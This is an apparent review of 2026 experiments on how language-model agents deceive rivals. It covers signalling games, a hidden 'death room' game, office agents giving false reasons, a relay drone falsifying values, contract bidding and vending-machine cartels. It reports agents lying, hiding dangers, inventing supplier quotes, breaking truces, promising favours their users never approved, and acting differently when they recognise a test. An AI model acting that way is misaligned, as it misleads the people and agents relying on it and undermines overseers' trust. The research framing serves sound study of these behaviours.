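Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight language models play the sender in the Crawford–Sobel game, where the sender wants the receiver's action to exceed the true number by a known bias. Each model saw the true number, which was between 0 and 1, along with the bias and the payoff rule, and then wrote a short message. Four were reasoning models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which work through a problem before answering, and four were non-reasoning models, such as GPT-4o. Together they sent 39,569 messages.

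The table shows how much the messages revealed about the number, on a scale from 0 (babbling) to 1 (everything). It leaves out Llama 3.3 70B, which broke the format rules in 16 percent of its messages.

| Bias | Most informative equilibrium | Models |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

When the bias was positive, the models revealed 1.8 to 4.5 times as much information as the equilibrium allows. But they usually reported the true number plus their bias, so the reports weren't honest in the sense of r = p. With a bias of 0.12, a model that saw 0.50 would typically report 0.62. A receiver that knows the bias can subtract it, but one that takes the report at face value does exactly what the sender wants. It made almost no difference whether the instructions stressed honesty or the model's own payoff.

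In equilibrium, the sender would name only an interval that contains the number. No model adopted this strategy unprompted. When the researchers told the models how many intervals the equilibrium has, the reasoning models named a correct interval in 20 to 99 percent of their messages, depending on the model and the bias. The other models almost never did. The reasoning models may have remembered the formula from their training data, so the researchers also asked for two more intervals than the equilibrium has, a number for which no equilibrium exists. Gemini 3.5 Flash still named an interval from the true equilibrium in 9 to 35 percent of its messages, while the others did so in at most 2 percent of theirs.

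Being candid served the reasoning models better than being vague, because the receiver was a statistical program that learned what each model's messages meant. With a bias of 0.12, a sender that reveals the number to this program loses 0.12², or about 0.014. A sender that names only one of the two equilibrium intervals (0 to 0.26, or 0.26 to 1) loses about 0.050 on average, because the program's guesses are less accurate. Hasani Balyani and colleagues therefore caution that their results don't show what the models would do when vagueness would benefit them.

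### Keeping a danger secret

In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) built a game on the Minecraft engine in which four AI agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent scores 2 if it has a food room to itself, 1 if it shares with one other, 0 if three or more share, and −1 in the death room. One agent learns which room is deadly, and the others don't know that anyone has this information. If everyone avoids the death room, at least two agents have to share food, so the informed agent has some reason to let another enter the death room.

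Eight leading models each played the informed agent 49 times. Their instructions said that their knowledge was secret and told them to maximise their score, but not to deceive. They behaved deceptively in 73 percent of runs, with rates from 6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100 percent for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6.

This figure uses a broad definition of deception that includes staying silent. The models misled others mainly through what they recommended or left out. Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that put another agent in the death room, while Opus 5 and Fable 5 usually proposed the death room to someone else. The researchers put only one of the 392 runs in the category for false statements about a room's safety or the agent's own knowledge.

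Deception gained the informed agent little. It got a food room to itself in 91 percent of runs, and that rate varied little with how it behaved. Honest warnings also had little effect. When the informed agent named the death room outright, at least one agent still entered it in 81 percent of runs, compared with 95 percent otherwise. Agents that questioned an honest warning entered the death room 44 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those that didn't. Some doubt is reasonable, because an agent that wanted a food room for itself could give the same warning about that room.

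In a second version, every agent knew that one of them had the information, but not which one. Deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, for example from 90 percent to 0 in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100 to 18 in Opus 5. It stayed high in Fable 5 and Grok 4.6. The other agents heeded the warnings, and someone entered the death room in only 1 of the 229 honest runs. The drop in deception fits the theory of disclosure, in which silence protects a sender only while listeners think it may have nothing to disclose.

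Outright lies became more common, though. The number of runs with false statements rose from 1 to 42, and Grok 4.6 accounted for 28 of them. In 39 of the 42, the informed agent denied having the information when asked. Casey and colleagues suspect that such questions caused much of the change, because an agent that has to answer must either tell the truth or lie.

Higher stakes for the victims mattered less. When the researchers told the informed agent that the death room was permanently fatal, only Opus 5's rate changed much, falling from 100 to 76 percent.

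### Making a model more honest

Casey and colleagues also tried two methods for making a model more honest. *Activation steering* pushes the model's internal activity toward a pattern associated with honest answers while the model runs. *Adversarial honesty training* adjusts the model itself so that it is more likely to answer honestly, even when disturbances to its input push it toward dishonest answers. Qwen3.6-27B played the informed agent, and three copies of Gemma 4 31B played the other agents. Each version played 49 runs.

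| Informed agent | Deceptive runs | Runs where another agent entered the death room | Runs where the informed agent had a food room to itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Strongest steering | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| Honesty training | 6% | 22% | 37% |

Some of the same researchers had helped to develop both methods, but for different tests, so the honesty carried over to a situation the methods weren't designed for. It also made the informed agent much less likely to get a room to itself. This may be partly due to the set-up, because the Gemma agents responded faster and could act on a warning before the informed agent had secured a room. Still, a principal that saw these results would have a reason to prefer the unmodified model, unless its rivals gave it something in return for honesty.

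Honest models also differed in how well they convinced others. Only 4 percent of listeners voiced doubts about the steered model's longer warnings, compared with 37 percent for the trained model's short ones. B might therefore distrust an honest forecaster because it explains itself badly, or trust a dishonest one because it explains itself well.

### Agents that serve different people

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) sets the conflict in an office. Four employees let their AI agents divide two tasks among them over Slack. Alice and Carol both want to avoid Bob because of his harassment and sexist comments, but one of them has to work with him. Their agents discover this in private messages, which they have instructions not to reveal. Another agent keeps asking them to explain their choices. Alice's agent can give a false reason, reveal the secret, refuse to explain, or give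 in.

Of these agents, 140 ran on seven models with publicly available weights, and 135 of those tried to keep their user away from Bob. Among the 135, 41 made false claims, for example that Alice was well prepared for the other task. Another 66 presented a true consideration as if it were their real reason, and 28 did neither. In 20 of the 41 cases, the agent had acknowledged in its private reasoning that the claim was false, and in 18 of those it then talked itself out of the doubt. The deception seldom settled the matter, because usually neither side gave in. Only 16 of 70 runs ended with both tasks properly staffed.

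Telling agents to protect a secret made them reveal it less often but also made them more deceptive. With no mention of confidentiality, 71 percent of agents revealed that their user wanted to avoid Bob. This fell to 29 percent with a general instruction and to 1 percent with a strong one. The share that avoided deception also fell, from 38 percent to about 20 percent. A company that tells its forecaster to guard commercial secrets could likewise end up sending false reports it never asked for.

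Telling agents to "never lie on Alice's behalf" didn't reduce false claims, which about 30 of 100 agents made with or without the instruction. With it, 16 agents made false claims without acknowledging the falsehood in their reasoning, up from 9 without it. Taraz and colleagues consider this a small effect, but it suggests that the ban made agents leave doubts out of their reasoning rather than stop lying.

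Two closed models made explicit false claims less often, Claude Opus 5 in 4 of 20 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 2 of 20. But when a colleague's meeting request provided an excuse, GPT-5.6 Sol presented the meeting as impossible to move in 8 of 10 runs. Kimi K3 rarely used this excuse, although all of its agents had misled others in the main experiment. A model's record in one situation may therefore be a poor guide to its behavior in another.

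In 31 of 180 cases, counting the closed models, the agents also promised the other side a favour that their user had never approved, such as help with a review. B would have to check that A's agent has the authority to make such an offer before relying on it.

These results all come from one scenario, in which the secret protects someone from a harasser. Many people would forgive a polite excuse in that situation, but a model might treat a commercial forecast differently.

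### False numbers in a relay

*Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment that comes closest to testing false forecasts. Two agents control drones that explore a grid where each cell is worth −1, 0, 1 or 2 points. In each round, a coordinator gives one drone, the relay, four cells with their true values. The relay then reports cells and values to its partner, which can't check them. The partner picks a cell, and the relay picks from those that remain. Both have instructions to maximise the team's score first and their own second.

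The relay can gain without hurting the team if it steers its partner to a cell worth 1 and takes a cell worth 2 itself. In one round it reported a cell worth 2 as worth 0, and a cell worth 1 as worth 2. The partner took the cell worth 1, and the relay took the one worth 2.

Over eight runs, 72 of the 128 reported values were false, with the share per run ranging from 37.5 to 75 percent. The most common changes turned a 2 into a 1 or a 1 into a 2. These small changes resemble shading because they alter the partner's choice without looking absurd.

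At least one false value doesn't fit this explanation. In another round, the relay reported a hazard worth −1 as worth 1, which would have lost the team points if the partner had gone there. The relay had the same goals in all eight runs. Without runs in which it had nothing to gain from a false report, we can't tell how many of the false values were strategic and how many were mistakes.

### Competing for a client

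In *Evolving Deception* (2026), Ying, Dai and colleagues had pairs of agents bid for a client's contract in 50 scenarios. Each bidder had a private profile listing its real abilities, costs and timetable. GPT-4o played the client and checked the bids against the profiles for false claims. When their instructions didn't mention deception, the six bidding models, all from 2025, made at least one false claim in 84 to 94 percent of single-round sessions.

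The researchers then let each agent study one session and rewrite its own instructions. The share of sessions with a false claim rose to 90–98 percent. Win rates rose much more, from 2–10 percent to 20–48 percent.

Ying and colleagues conclude that competition drives agents toward deception because deception wins. Their results are better evidence that deception is common than that it wins. False claims were already almost universal before the rewriting, so the extra victories may have come from bids that were more persuasive in general. In contests over several rounds, explicit permission to deceive made false claims more frequent in all seven pairings of models but did not raise the reported win rate in any of them.

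Guidance to become more honest reduced the share of turns in which Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 were deceptive to about 40 percent, but they made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four under neutral guidance. Honest strategies also transferred less well to new scenarios. Across nine of them, Qwen3-Max won every time with a deceptive strategy taken from an earlier scenario and 67 percent of the time with an honest one.

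### Rival vending machines

The startup Andon Labs runs much longer tests. In its *Vending-Bench 2*, a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year, and its score is the money it has at the end. Vending-Bench Arena puts several machines at the same location, and the agents running them can email, trade with and pay each other.

In one early test, a Claude model organised a price cartel. Futurism reports that it also "deliberately directed competitors to expensive suppliers" and denied this several simulated months later. The supplier advice is the behaviour in the Arena most like a false report between rivals, because it could raise a competitor's costs.

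In July 2026, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 competed as sellers. According to TechFeed, each knew that its rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because they all used human pseudonyms. Drinks cost them $1.50 a bottle, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15. According to TechCrunch's account, quoted in Reece (2026), the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14.

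TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* and Vending Times report Andon Labs' finding that Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and Kimi K3 broke one. Opus 5 also invented quotes from competing suppliers to get better prices. At one point it noted that price-fixing might violate US antitrust law, but it later proposed similar arrangements.

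These counts show how far a rival could rely on each model's promises. They don't measure good conduct, because a model that refused to fix prices would have no truces to break, and a model that breaks one gives customers a lower price. Breaking truces also didn't clearly earn a model more money. TechFeed reports that one round ended with balances of about $7,400 for Sol, $7,000 for Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3.

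Results on other models show no steady trend:

- In April 2026, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 with "clean tactics", while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) attributes this account to Sam Altman, whose company makes GPT-5.5.
- Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that this model joined fewer cartels and showed none of its predecessors' deceptive behaviour, but also earned less.
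- Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5, released soon afterwards, as a step back toward the earlier models.
- In September, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 played four Arena games. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that none of them colluded but all three deceived suppliers. Opus 5.5 calculated fake price histories, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 concealed duplicate shipments.

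Developers' own tests may not predict behaviour under competition. TechFeed notes that days before the July results came out, Anthropic announced that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models.

Unenforced messages can also help agents act more consistently and cooperate. Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, had small models play four repeated games, with or without one-sentence messages before each round. With messages, the agents switched actions 19 percent of the time instead of 64 percent, and both chose the cooperative action more often, even in the prisoner's dilemma. But these messages were about what each agent would do next, which its partner would see moments later, while a false forecast can go undetected for much longer.

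### How close these experiments come to forecasts

| Experiment | What the sender reports | Who hears it |
|---|---|---|
| Crawford–Sobel game | A number it knows exactly | A program with a different aim |
| Relay | Values it knows exactly | A teammate |
| *Four Bridges* | The location of a danger | Competitors |
| *Trilemma* | Reasons for a choice | Colleagues' agents |
| *Evolving Deception* | Its own abilities, costs and timetable | A client |
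| Vending-Bench Arena | Prices, quotes and promises | Competitors and suppliers |

None of these experiments had a model tell a rival its probability for an uncertain event. The agents that inflated their confidence to get selected reported probabilities to a coordinator, not a rival, and the language-model traders had no stake outside their market.

This gap matters because models might shade forecasts more readily than they lie about facts. Shading is harder to detect, and a model that reports 60 percent when it believes 70 may not see that as lying. Some agents in *Trilemma* persuaded themselves that a false claim was true, which suggests how a model could come to see shading as honest. However, a model has to work out which direction of shading helps its principal, and it may not do this unless something prompts it to.

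### Honest by default, or only without pressure?

This evidence could mean that models are honest by default. The senders in the Crawford–Sobel game revealed nearly everything, even when their instructions emphasised their own payoff. GPT-5.6 Terra almost always warned its competitors about the death room. Explicit lies were rare in *Four Bridges* until other agents began asking questions.

The other reading is that models become less honest when keeping a rival uninformed would help them reach a goal. The same models behave differently across settings. Claude Sonnet 5 revealed its information in the Crawford–Sobel game but deceived its competitors in 59 percent of its *Four Bridges* runs. Kimi K3 revealed just as much in the Crawford–Sobel game, but all its agents misled others in *Trilemma*.

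The second reading has more support. The Crawford–Sobel results are the best evidence for default honesty, but even there the sender shaded its report when it had nothing to gain from hiding the number. Pressure affects models differently, though. Terra and Opus 5 had identical goals in *Four Bridges*, but their deception rates were 6 and 100 percent, respectively. So B has little reason to assume an untested model will be honest, but some reason to think testing can find one that usually is.

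The comparison between settings is also confounded, because the experiments that found the most deception differed from the Crawford–Sobel game in several ways, including instructions to keep secrets, longer conversations and a chance to win. To separate the two readings, an experiment would have to keep the task fixed and change only how much an agent gains from a false report.

The two-firm example could serve as that task. A's model would receive evidence that supports a known probability of strong demand, report a probability to B, and then choose A's own production or price. That choice would show what probability the model acts on. B could be a program that treats every report as accurate, or one that has learned from many earlier rounds what A's reports usually mean.

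| The firms choose | B's program | Report that earns A the most |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities | Trusts every report | Below A's belief |
| Quantities | Has learned what reports mean | The same number every time |
| Prices | Trusts every report | Above A's belief |
| Prices | Has learned what reports mean | One that reveals A's belief |

In the second row, A earns more by revealing nothing than by revealing the truth, even if B understands its reports. Hasani Balyani and colleagues did not include such a case.

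A model that is honest by default would report its belief in all four rows. A model that puts profit ahead of honesty would understate demand in the first row, hide it in the second and overstate it in the third. A model that shades its reports out of habit, as the senders in the Crawford–Sobel game seemed to, would do so even when reporting to the program that can undo the shading. Simple errors of judgment wouldn't change direction when the market changes, and they would show up in A's production as well as in its report.

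The researchers could then vary the size of the gain, starting from zero, and the wording of A's goal. If a model's reports have a standard deviation of five percentage points across runs, about 100 runs of each version would be enough to detect an average shift of two points 80% of the time.

Experimenters would also have to deal with models that recognise a test. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports Andon Labs' finding that Claude Fable 5.2 knew it was in Vending-Bench 2 and remembered details from the paper about it. The model suspected that complaints and supplier failures were part of the test, placed only small orders, and came twelfth. Casey and colleagues expect suspicious models to deceive less, which would make their own figures for deception too low, while Taraz and colleagues found that awareness of a test didn't suppress deception. Experimenters could make the test harder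 to recognise by mixing the forecasts into a long run of ordinary business tasks. They could also roughly estimate the effect of suspicion by comparing the runs in which a model voiced it with the rest.
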